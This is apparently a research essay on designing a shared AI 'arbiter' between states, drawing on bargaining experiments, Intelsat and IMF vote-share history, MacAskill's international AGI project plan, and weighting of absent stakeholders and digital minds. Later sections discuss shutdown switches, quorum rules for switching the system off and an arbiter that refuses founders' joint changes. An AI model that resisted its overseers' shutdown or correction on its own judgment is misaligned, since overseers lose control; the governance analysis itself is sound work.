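Stastny and colleagues used two methods to train agents to play these games repeatedly. In the first, an agent learns to cooperate according to a rule the developer chooses, such as maximising the total payoff or avoiding inequality. It also learns how to punish its partner, and does so when the partner seems to cheat. In the second, the agent takes into account how its partner is learning, and the developer doesn't choose a rule.

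They then paired agents that had trained separately. In two other games with only one obvious way to cooperate, these agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, pairs that followed the same rule did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs that followed different rules did much worse. The scoring was lenient, since a pair got full marks for the best outcome under any of the rules.

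The failures had two causes. In the concert game, an agent didn't count its partner's choice of the other concert as cheating, but it had no way to respond, so the two could keep going to different concerts. In the coin game, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. This kind of mistake could be dangerous between states, because an AI might treat an honest disagreement about a treaty as a violation.

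Agents trained by the second method also failed in the concert game, even though nobody had given them different ideas of fairness. Agents from different training runs had settled on different concerts. Two countries could therefore end up with incompatible negotiators by accident, even if both used the same training method.

### Flexible and stubborn negotiators

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a list of acceptable rules instead of just one. The agent starts with one rule and picks again from its list if it sees that its partner is following another reasonable rule. It punishes its partner only after ruling out this kind of disagreement. They call agents that can switch rules like this norm-adaptive.

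If both agents accept the same two rules and each picks one at random, they have an even chance of matching on each attempt, so they need two attempts on average. In the concert game, agents came close to the Pareto frontier when their lists shared at least one rule, and failed to coordinate only when the lists shared none. Cooperation also improved significantly in the coin game when at least one agent was flexible.

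But a partner can exploit a flexible agent. If the agent accepts two rules and its partner accepts only one, they will always end up using the partner's rule. The table shows how this affects two developers whose agents play the concert game. The first developer prefers to maximise the total, and the second prefers to help the worse-off player. We ignore any rounds the agents lose before they match.

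| | Second agent accepts only its own rule | Second agent accepts both rules |
|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts only its own rule | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| First agent accepts both rules | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each developer does best with a stubborn agent if the other developer's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. So a developer gains by being the first to build a stubborn agent and prove that it can't be changed. If the developers have to choose without knowing what the other has done, then in one equilibrium each builds a stubborn agent with probability one third. Both agents are then stubborn, and get nothing, in one case out of nine.

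The danger depends on how much the rules differ. In the running example, A prefers the egalitarian solution, worth about 73 to A and 53 to B, while B prefers Nash's solution, worth 70 to A and 60 to B. Both lose far more from having no deal than from using the other's rule, so the same calculation gives a failure rate of only about 1 in 200. A clear leader and a distant follower might disagree much more about what is fair, and each would then have more reason to send a stubborn negotiator.

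Real negotiations could go differently for several reasons. The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs exactly, so they couldn't gain by lying about them. They chose from a short list of rules that their designers had written, and couldn't explain their choices to each other. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to discuss which principles they should use, in the hope of resolving their disagreements. Such agents might find a rule that neither developer had thought of, but a developer would still have a reason to train its agent to be hard to persuade.

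## What happened to founding vote shares in international organisations

States have often built a joint body and given each founder a set share of the votes. They then had decades to reconsider the terms, unlike the students in the bargaining experiments. In some of these bodies the founding shares changed as power shifted, and in others they hardly changed.

A narrow majority can give a party much more as a vote share than as a party weight. If A has 52% of the votes in the running example and a simple majority decides, A can choose X every time and leave B with nothing. An arbiter that gives A a party weight of 0.52 chooses Z. States therefore bargain over which decisions need more than a simple majority, as well as over the vote shares.

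### Intelsat's founding shares

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains, the United States could have built the network alone. But John F. Kennedy's government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a shared system made better propaganda. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival network, but realised they lacked the technology and settled for the best deal they could get.

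The members signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Each had votes in proportion to its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought puts the resulting American share at 60.1%, but the annex to the treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), gives 61.0%. The annex's figure fits the rest of the deal better. New members could take at most 17% of the votes between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion. An American share of 61.0% could therefore fall no lower than 50.6%, while a share of 60.1% could have fallen to 49.9%, short of a majority.

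The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. On fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, it needed another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For certain decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. European governments could delay those decisions, but they couldn't block them permanently if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

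### How the members cut the American share

In return for accepting these terms, the Europeans got a promise to renegotiate. The governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. Both sides expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger bargaining position later. The American negotiators knew they were giving up later influence in exchange for early control, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

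The talks ran from 1969 to 1971. According to a paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the United States wanted Intelsat to have a worldwide monopoly, but most European countries and Japan wanted to keep the option of regional networks so that their own electronics companies would get some of the business. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise that became the basis of the final text, which took effect in February 1973.

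| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for votes | Expected use | Actual use |
| American share | 61.0%, with a floor of 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| Important decisions | American votes plus 12.5 points | Two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or all but three governors |
| Manager | Comsat, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
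| Separate regional networks | Not allowed | Possible after a set procedure |

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the published text of the permanent terms, divides any votes above the 40% cap equally among the other governors. If American use came to 52% and there were 20 other governors, each would gain 0.6 percentage points, which would matter much more to a country with 1% of the votes than to one with 10%.

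With 40% of the votes, the United States could still keep the others from reaching two thirds. But a decision could also pass if all but three of the governors approved it, however few votes they held. The United States could therefore no longer block all the other governors by itself, and needed at least three of them on its side to stop a decision from passing this way.

### Why the United States gave up its majority

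The treaty set a date for the report and made one government responsible for calling the conference, so nobody had to win a vote to open the talks. But it couldn't force the United States to accept the outcome. The interim terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them. New terms needed approval from two thirds of the members, who together had to hold at least two thirds of the shares, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to sign.

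One reason it didn't is that it had already got most of what it wanted. The telephone company AT&T had planned a network of satellites in lower orbits. That network would have needed expensive ground stations and mainly served rich countries. The American government preferred satellites that stay above the same point on the Equator, because poorer countries and military units in the field could use them with simpler equipment. The government used its early influence to get that system, which covered the world by 1969, so control over later decisions mattered less to it.

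The allies also had some leverage. Any member could leave with three months' notice, and a global network was of little use without ground stations abroad. Breaking the promise to renegotiate would have spoiled the propaganda value of a cooperative project. These considerations probably helped, but the government they influenced wanted its partners to stay and expected its lead to shrink anyway.

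The new vote shares didn't settle Intelsat's future. France and Germany launched their own regional satellite in 1974, and in 1984 Ronald Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. *Communication Breakdown* describes how private satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables spread until, in 2000, the United States moved to privatise the organisation. A Clinton White House paper reported that many observers, including Intelsat itself, thought the organisation's treaty structure was too rigid for new markets. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

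### When outside options force a revision

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy explains such differences by how much competition an organisation faces. His book *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) applies the logic of the earlier example, in which B could leave the arbiter, to whole organisations. In his 2015 article *Explaining Institutional Change*, he argues that organisations with many competitors quickly come to reflect changes in their members' power, because a dissatisfied member can take its business elsewhere. Where there is little competition, the old distribution of power lasts longer because members have poor outside options.

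Lipscy tests this on the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), both designed at the same conference in 1944. They have similar members and both give richer countries more votes. But a country that wants a loan for a dam can ask regional banks, other governments or private investors, whereas few lenders can rescue a country during a financial crisis. The theory therefore predicts that vote shares will change more easily at the Bank than at the Fund, and his evidence supports this.

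The comparison holds a lot constant, so it is stronger evidence than Intelsat alone. But it covers only two organisations, and neither could use force against a member that left.

Leaving doesn't always work either. In the 1920s, Brazil and Spain demanded permanent seats on the Council of the League of Nations. As a compromise, other members offered them seats they could keep for as long as the Assembly re-elected them. Both refused and announced that they would withdraw. Spain changed its mind, but Brazil left and never returned. Its departure didn't hurt the other members enough to make them give it a permanent seat.

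### The IMF's quotas

Each IMF member has a quota, which determines how much money it contributes and most of its votes. The formula that guides quotas gives a weight of 50% to the size of the member's economy, 30% to its openness to trade and other international payments, 15% to how much its receipts from abroad vary, and 5% to its reserves. A final adjustment slightly reduces the differences between members, so a country that scores 100 times as high as another gets about 79 times the share.

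The formula doesn't change anyone's quota automatically. The Fund reviews quotas at least every five years, but a change needs 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any change by itself. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (January 2026) still listed it as the only member with this power, though the review is informal and relies partly on conversations with language models.

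The United States held about a third of the votes in the International Monetary Fund at its creation, and its share has since fallen a long way. But in the 1970s, when that share was about to drop below 20%, the members raised the majority needed to amend the Fund's rules from 80% to 85%, so the United States kept its veto over amendments. An arbiter's builders could overlook a similar veto if they watched the party weights and ignored the rule for changing them.

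Later revisions have been slow. In 2010 the members agreed to move about 6% of the quotas towards emerging economies and countries with too small a share. The change took effect only in 2016, because the US Congress waited five years to approve it. In December 2023 the Fund's governors agreed to raise all quotas by half, which brought in more money but left the shares unchanged. They postponed the argument over which countries' shares should shrink. China has about 6% of the votes, though its economy is roughly a sixth of the world's.

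China hasn't relied on the reviews. In development lending, where competition is easier, it helped found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which began work in 2016. The bank weights votes by contributions, and its members include Britain and the Netherlands but not the United States.

### The Security Council and the EU Council

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can each veto any substantive decision. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two thirds of all UN members, including all five permanent members, so each of the five can also block an amendment that would remove its veto.

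No country has gained or lost a permanent seat on the UN Security Council since 1945, although the government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia inherited the Soviet Union's in 1991. Germany and Japan have larger economies than Britain and France, but neither has a permanent seat. The Council has been enlarged once, in 1965, when the number of elected members rose from six to ten, which the permanent members could accept because it gave no other country a veto.

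The Security Council's frozen permanent seats may be easier to tolerate because powerful states can sometimes ignore the Council. For example, NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 without the Council's authorisation. If the Council could have stopped the bombing, excluded countries would have had more reason to fight for permanent seats, and permanent members would have had more reason to keep theirs.

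The Council of the European Union, where member governments vote on laws, has changed its voting weights several times. It began in 1958 with 4 votes each for France, Germany and Italy, 2 each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and 1 for Luxembourg. A decision on a proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Despite its positive weight, Luxembourg could never change the result, because the other countries all had even numbers of votes and so could never supply exactly 11.

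Governments renegotiated the EU's voting weights as more countries joined. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany had 29 votes and Poland had 27, although Germany had more than twice as many people. The Treaty of Lisbon replaced these negotiated numbers with a rule that most decisions need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. A country's influence now changes with its population without a new treaty.

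Every government had to ratify the change, including those that would lose influence. Poland resisted it, and the others agreed to delay the new rule until 2014. For over two years after that, any member could ask for a vote under the old weights. The EU could also compensate members in other areas, for example with money or exemptions from particular policies. A and B would find this kind of deal harder if an arbiter controlled everything they cared about and any compensation had to come out of the same fixed total.

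### What vote weights should reflect

In *On the Weights of Nations* (2006), the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which voting weights would do the most good for the people the delegates represent. They concluded that a country's vote should count in proportion to how much its people, taken together, stand to gain on average when the result goes their delegate's way.

A country's voting weight needn't be proportional to its population. Suppose everyone cares equally about a proposal and each person is as likely to support it as to oppose it, independently of everyone else. Each country's delegate votes with that country's majority. On average, the majority outnumbers the minority by about 800 people in a country of 1 million and by about 8,000 in a country of 100 million. The larger country has 100 times as many people but only 10 times as much at stake, so it should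 get 10 times the weight.

Opinions in a country are rarely independent. If each country instead contains the same number of blocs, and everyone in a bloc agrees, the gap grows in proportion to population, and so should the weight. Founders who disagree about how people form opinions will therefore disagree about fair weights, even if they share a goal.

An arbiter would avoid part of this problem. A delegate can only vote yes or no, so the delegate's weight has to reflect how strongly people feel. An arbiter that adds utilities already has a measure of that, provided the parties have agreed on units and reported honestly. Barberà and Jackson's approach is still a useful test of a founding bargain because military strength plays no part in the weights it produces, so the permanent members of the Security Council would have trouble defending their vetoes by it.

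### How long constitutions last

National constitutions give a much larger sample than the few organisations above. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton used data on constitutions written since 1789 to estimate that half are replaced within 19 years. Thomas Jefferson had proposed in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that one generation couldn't bind the next.

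Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed and written with more groups involved. This suggests that a revision clause can help a deal survive. But the evidence is correlational, and countries that can agree on an inclusive constitution may have been more stable to begin with.

The short average life of constitutions is also only weak evidence that an arbiter's terms would change. Constitutions often end in coups, revolutions or defeats in war, which the builders might design an arbiter to prevent. If it succeeded, people would lose the usual ways of getting rid of founding terms they dislike.

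### The Intelsat for AGI proposal

The philosopher William MacAskill used Intelsat as the model for a project in which several democracies would build AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan, including a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the supply of computer chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by share of ownership in the project.

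| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| For sale in stages to other countries and to companies | 23% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |

To be in good standing, a country would have to stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The reserved 10% is partly meant to reward outsiders for not training them.

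A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model, any change to the treaty, and the AI's alignment targets, would need two thirds of the votes. The alignment targets are the basic content of the document that describes how the AI should behave, and MacAskill wants limits on them so that the AI isn't loyal to one country or person. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the plan gets most of the benefits of an international project by giving other countries influence over relatively few decisions.

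The main reason for such a large American share is feasibility, because the United States leads in AI and the most likely alternative is a project it controls entirely. It would gain money, talent and a secure supply of chips by sharing control. Its partners could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, which gives them more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the votes should be fixed and weighted. After AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. If votes followed population, the fastest-growing country could take over. One vote per country would instead give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

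Fixed votes can become unfair too, as conceded in the same note. If two countries start with equal populations and equal votes, and one grows tenfold, each of its citizens then has a tenth of the influence of a citizen of the other. This is one reason to make the arrangement temporary. Another is that people should be able to design a better system with more thought and help from advanced AI. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first.

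### Weak points in the proposal

MacAskill expects many of the plan's details to be wrong. He worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power, and says the small group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world. He published the plan as unfinished work that he didn't intend to pursue.

The voting rule could fail in its purpose by letting the United States set the alignment targets alone. Companies may buy equity from the 23% for sale, but they can't vote. If they bought all of it, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5% of those. That would be enough if the two-thirds rule counts only shares that carry votes. The plan's summary also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that condition.

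A larger doubt is whether partners could rely on the promise to renegotiate. In the 1960s the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought's Intelsat report accepts that if American dominance in AI instead grows over time, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The project might also become so powerful that it was effectively a world government. Its partners would then have little leverage in the renegotiation, and the United States could use its 52% of the vote to veto any new treaty.

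The draft doesn't specify what happens if the talks fail. For an arbiter, that could matter more than the deadline. In the earlier example, A and B split 100 units 66 to 34, and B later grows stronger. If the old terms continue until both sides agree to new ones, as Intelsat's did, A can keep its 66 by refusing every offer. If the old terms expire when B's period of strength begins and the parties bargain again, A has the same reason to attack at the founding as it would without an arbiter.

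A default between these extremes can work. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the split could move to 52 to 48, as it did under the arbiter that either party could leave. The founders would have to guess the size of the shift in advance, and if they guessed wrong, one side might prefer to fight.

In Intelsat, no one could have made the United States honour its promise to renegotiate, but an arbiter's builders could program it to apply the new split of weights on the agreed date.

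### Leaving, starving and switching off

Members of all these organisations could resist by leaving, withholding money or building a competitor, which an arbiter might not allow. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and educational agency, gives each country one vote, and in 1984 the United States threatened to leave because it objected to the agency's programmes and staff. Intelsat couldn't stop France and Germany from launching a satellite. An arbiter with control over weapons or most of the world's chips could stop B from building a rival, and it wouldn't need B's annual contribution to keep running.

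Intelsat's successful revision of its vote shares is therefore poor evidence that a dominant party would agree to revise an arbiter's weights. The Security Council, whose permanent seats have not changed, may be a better guide to what happens when a party can veto its own demotion. The comparison is imperfect, because countries without permanent seats can ignore the Council when it suits them.

MacAskill's plan tries to provide some of the missing leverage, to stop the United States from seizing the project after it has built AGI. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its model parameters and divide them among the founders so that nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed.

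If any founder could switch off an arbiter alone, a violator could turn off enforcement just before breaking the deal. Nine founders could require six of them to agree to a shutdown, which would protect them from both a single violator and an arbiter that most of them had come to oppose. A and B can only choose between letting either of them switch the arbiter off alone and requiring both to agree, which would keep it running for as long as one of them is happy with its share.

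## People who are absent from the bargain

A switch protects whoever holds it. An arbiter that A and B build would also affect people in other countries, people not yet born, and perhaps animals and AI systems. None of them would hold a switch or take part in the talks.

A party's share of a bargain depends on what it could get by refusing, and on how much its refusal would hurt the others. Absent stakeholders can't refuse an arbiter that others build, and people who don't exist yet can't threaten anyone, so A and B give up nothing by ignoring them.

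### A third group in the running example

Suppose C is a country with no AI industry, and A and B have a fourth option, policy V. V is the same compromise as Z, except that A and B also pay to keep their new industries from polluting C.

| | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Policy Y | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Policy Z | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Policy V | 65 | 55 | 100 |
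| No deal | 40 | 20 | 30 |

A and B both prefer Z to V, so an arbiter that counts only A and B never chooses V, whatever their party weights. Under Z, C ends up worse off than if nobody had built the arbiter. Leaving C out of the weighted sum has the same effect as giving C a weight of zero, so this can happen even if the arbiter isn't hostile to C.

Requiring Pareto-optimality doesn't help C either. Even if we count all three groups, Z is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps C makes A or B worse off.

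If C had a seat and could veto the deal, it would reject Z. Nash's formula would then multiply three gains instead of two and select V. A seat without a veto would only give C a chance to persuade the others.

C doesn't need much weight to change the result. If A and B split the remaining weight equally, the arbiter switches from Z to V once C's weight passes 1/21, or about 5%. If A and B each lost 20 points under V instead of 5, C would need more than a sixth of the weight.

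### When a party cares about the absent

C can also gain if A cares about it. Suppose A values each point for C at 0.11 points of its own. V is then worth 76 to A, and an arbiter with equal weights on A and B chooses V, by 65.5 to 65. But if A's weight later falls to 0.4, the arbiter chooses Z, by 64 to 63.4. C drops from 100 to 0, although A cares about it as much as before. A's concern also means that B could put pressure on A by threatening to harm C.

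People not yet born have to rely on this kind of concern, and it may be weak. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) cites a review of 41 studies that tried to measure how much people discount the future. The annual rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains matter more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains don't matter at all. Much of the variation seems to come from how the researchers asked the question. An arbiter's builders could therefore make A look generous or indifferent towards its descendants through their choice of questionnaire.

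### Grounds for choosing weights

If C is to have its own weight, the founders need some basis for setting it. The table uses rough current figures for the United States, China and everyone else.

| Basis | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present power, measured by economic output | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Equal weight per person | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| Equal weight per state in the United Nations | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |

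China would get about the same weight by population as by economic output, so the United States would object most to counting people. Both would object to counting states, which would give Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people the same weight as India. Output also overstates other countries' power, because few of them could build a rival arbiter. A measure based on advanced AI chips would give the United States a much larger share.

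To avoid a self-serving answer, Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls asked what people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would turn out to be. Harsanyi assumed an equal chance of being anyone, so a rational chooser would want the highest average utility, which gives each person equal weight. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the choosers shouldn't rely on such odds and would instead make the worst-off group as well off as possible.

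Suppose each number in the table of policies is the utility of a typical member of that group. If the three groups are the same size, both approaches favour V. If C contains fewer than one person in 21, and A and B are equally large, Harsanyi's average is highest under Z. Rawls's approach still favours V, because the worst-off group gets 55 instead of 0. (Rawls himself compared people's income, rights and opportunities, not their utilities.)

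Rawls included later generations by supposing that the choosers don't know which generation they belong to. This works less well if the arbiter's policy determines how many people will ever live, since it isn't clear who should be behind the veil of ignorance. A more practical problem is that A and B already know who they are. The students in Vienna who judged what was fair before their quiz didn't seem to feel bound by that judgment afterwards, and governments may behave the same way.

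### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should serve humanity as a whole. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agree. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI designed to help Fred would go by his wish for the diamond rather than his request for box A.

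The proposal considers how strong and clear people's preferences are instead of taking a majority vote, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Stopping something also takes less agreement than making it happen. The AI could replace the procedure itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured another one. This option is meant to keep the programmers' mistakes from becoming permanent, although the programmers would still choose the starting point.

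Yudkowsky thought that programmers had no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and he didn't want to give people a reason to fight over the initial design. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking themselves what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. They know he won't program it to follow the Qur'an, so the best they can hope for is that he includes everyone, Muslims among them. Yudkowsky would likewise advise the al-Qaeda programmers to include everyone.

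The argument works best when each side fears that the other will build the AI alone. If A and B build it together, each already has a say, so neither needs to include C to protect itself.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, includes everyone now alive but leaves out animals, the dead and any aliens, partly because they "aren't here to protest and withdraw political support". If living people would want animals protected after careful thought, the AI would protect them. A small group that cared strongly might be enough, because most people would gain little from hurting animals. Animals would therefore be in the position of C when A cares about it, and their protection would depend on how much people care about them and how much weight those people have.

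Arbital includes infants and uncontacted tribes, who have no political power, partly because they will be present in the future the AI shapes. But the same is true of people not yet born, so this seems a poor reason for including only people alive today.

Equal weight may also be dangerous if the disagreement point is badly chosen. Under one proposal, everyone's representatives would negotiate, and a randomly chosen person would become dictator if they failed to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. A 1% chance of hell slightly outweighs a 99% chance of the best future, so the others would concede everything to avoid the draw. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed with Thomas Cederborg that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the disagreement point.

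### Objections from the powerful

Baum argues that designers must decide at the outset whose values count and how to measure and combine them, because the AI's answers to these questions would depend on whom it asked. People left out at the start may depend on those included to admit them, just as women in many countries got the vote only when men voted to give it to them. Baum thinks an AI will probably give future generations little consideration if its designers leave them out.

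Powerful people may refuse to sign an agreement that ignores their power. A commenter on Arbital lists people with incompatible demands. One person wants equal weight for everyone alive, a rich person wants weight in proportion to present influence, another wants to include everyone who has ever lived, and someone with many children wants to include future generations. The commenter doubts that any of these demands is obvious enough for everyone to settle on. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach would be to give each person just enough influence that they don't want to defect.

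In the earlier example of a shift in power, A expected 56 of the 100 units from fighting and B expected 24, so they could give C at most 20 before one of them would rather fight. If a war would destroy 60 units instead of 20, A would expect 28 and B 12, so they could give C up to 60. A and B can therefore give C more when a war would destroy more, although nothing forces them to.

AI might create so much wealth that nobody minds sharing. The commenter thinks this could satisfy people who just want happy, ordinary lives. It wouldn't satisfy those who care about what happens in the rest of the world, because their wishes can conflict however rich everyone becomes.

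### Counting heads when numbers can be chosen

Giving each person equal weight rewards anyone who can change the number of people. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first builds an AI that follows the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the values of those who remain.

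The founders could prevent this by counting the people alive on a fixed date. But each country would then have a reason to raise its numbers before that date, just as A and B had a reason to arm before the talks. The count would also reflect the effects of earlier killings. Baum points out that Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and on later generations, would be far more numerous today without genocide.

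Digital minds make the problem much worse. Suppose countries A and B each have 100 million people, and A creates 900 million conscious AI citizens by copying software. If the arbiter counts everyone equally, A's weight rises from 50% to 91%. B would have to make copies too to keep its share, and both might end up creating people only to gain weight. Fixing each country's weight would stop the race, but the weights could become unfair as populations changed.

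*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) warns that mass-produced digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. This is partly because there could be so many of them, but they might also be much better than humans at turning resources into well-being (*Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*). If a digital mind gets twice as much well-being from every unit of resources as a human does, an arbiter that maximizes total well-being, weighting both equally, would give all the resources to the digital mind.

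Range scaling would prevent this by giving every mind's utilities the same range, but a group of digital minds could still win by making copies. The founders could make copies share the original's vote, but a million copies would then together have no more influence than one human, even if they had lived separate lives and come to disagree with each other. In his earlier paper, Baum accepts that AIs could control the outcome if they had votes, but he compares denying them votes for that reason to apartheid in South Africa.

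Whether some minds ever exist may depend on the weights. If living humans prefer to stay as they are, an arbiter that counts only them might never allow anyone to create technologically enhanced "posthumans". Baum notes that giving posthumans standing in advance would let the AI balance their wish to exist against that preference. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue more generally in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that current human norms won't always suit such different beings.

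### Experiments on leaving something for others

Economists and psychologists have tested how people treat successors who can't reward or punish them. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Hauser and colleagues gave groups of five people a pool of 100 units, from which each person could take up to 20. If a group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing.

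When people decided individually how much to take, a minority of greedy players almost always exhausted the pool within a few groups. One greedy player is enough, because four people who take 10 units each and one who takes 20 use up 60. In other groups, all five people voted on how much to take, and each received the median of the proposals. These groups consistently preserved the pool.

A calculation shows why voting helped. Suppose two thirds of people would take 10 units and the rest would take 20. A random group of five has a 13% chance of including nobody who would take 20, but a 79% chance of having a majority who would take 10. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* likewise attributes the result to prosocial majorities restraining the others.

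Hauser and colleagues also found that voting worked only if it bound everyone. An arbiter could make an agreement binding, but it would protect C only if the founders who controlled it wanted it to. With only two founders, there is no majority to outvote the greedier one, and if both are greedy, a binding agreement only helps them coordinate their exploitation of C.

Members of a group may be able to protect later generations by punishing each other. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) reports an experiment in which each group had to contribute a minimum amount to provide something that only later groups would enjoy. Groups seldom reached the minimum when their members couldn't punish each other. Allowing punishment helped, but only partly. This suggests that A could sometimes stop B from taking from later generations,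 as long as A was willing to accept a loss to punish B.

People also leave more for others if they might need it themselves. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some participants a 50% chance of receiving the resource they passed on. These participants cooperated more with the next group, except when the experimenters played sounds of people chatting. Chang and colleagues suspect that the sounds made the group seem larger, which made a personal benefit seem less likely. A country that could imagine losing its seat might similarly be kinder to those without one.

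In the experiment most relevant to an arbiter, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016, *Negotiating with the future*) had groups of three choose between an option that paid them more and a sustainable option that left more for later groups. In some groups, one member represented a future generation and negotiated with the other two. Of these groups, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the groups without a representative.

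The spokesperson had no way to punish the others, so sympathy or argument must have changed their choices. But 40% took the larger payment, even though choosing the smaller one would have cost them only a modest sum. The future was also much closer than it would be for an arbiter. In a similar game described in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, the next generation was four people who arrived about a week later. None of the experiments tested whether governments would give up power for people living centuries later.

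### Asking the public

AI companies have also asked people outside the company how their systems should behave. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic selected statements that had support across different groups of opinion, so a majority couldn't simply impose its view. The resulting document overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility.

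Later projects included people outside the United States. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated their conversations with 21 AI models. The models' rankings depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about the rules for its models. Respondents largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of those they disputed.

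These projects show that developers can collect opinions from people who have no seat in the negotiations, though not from people who are not yet born. But the company chose whom to invite and what to do with the answers, so participants had influence only because the company allowed it. Most of the questions were also about how a chatbot should behave, and people who agree that a chatbot should be impartial may still disagree about how much weight their country should have in an arbiter.

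### Reserved weight

The founders could write a permanent weight for absent stakeholders into the arbiter's objective. In the running example, a weight of 5% would be enough to get V for C. Once the arbiter is running, it can enforce this weight the same way it enforces A's and B's.

The main danger is renegotiation. Suppose that in the example of a shift in power, A gets 61 units, B gets 29 and C gets 10. B then grows until it needs 48 units to stay. If C's share is protected, A has to fall to 42. If A and B may change the terms whenever they both agree, they can take C's 10 units, which leaves A with 52 and B no worse off. So a revision clause that lets the weights follow power puts C at risk, and C may be better off if its share is frozen.

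For this reason the arbiter would have to refuse to change C's weight even when A and B both wanted it to. A and B would also have to be unable to switch the arbiter off together and build another one without C.

Forethought's plan for an international AGI project reserves 10% of equity for countries in good standing, with half split equally between countries and half by population. India, with over a sixth of the world's people, would get only about 1% of the total equity. The draft treaty promises these countries a share of profits, but lists influence over decisions only as a benefit for members. Such reserved equity might make outsiders richer without changing what the AI does.

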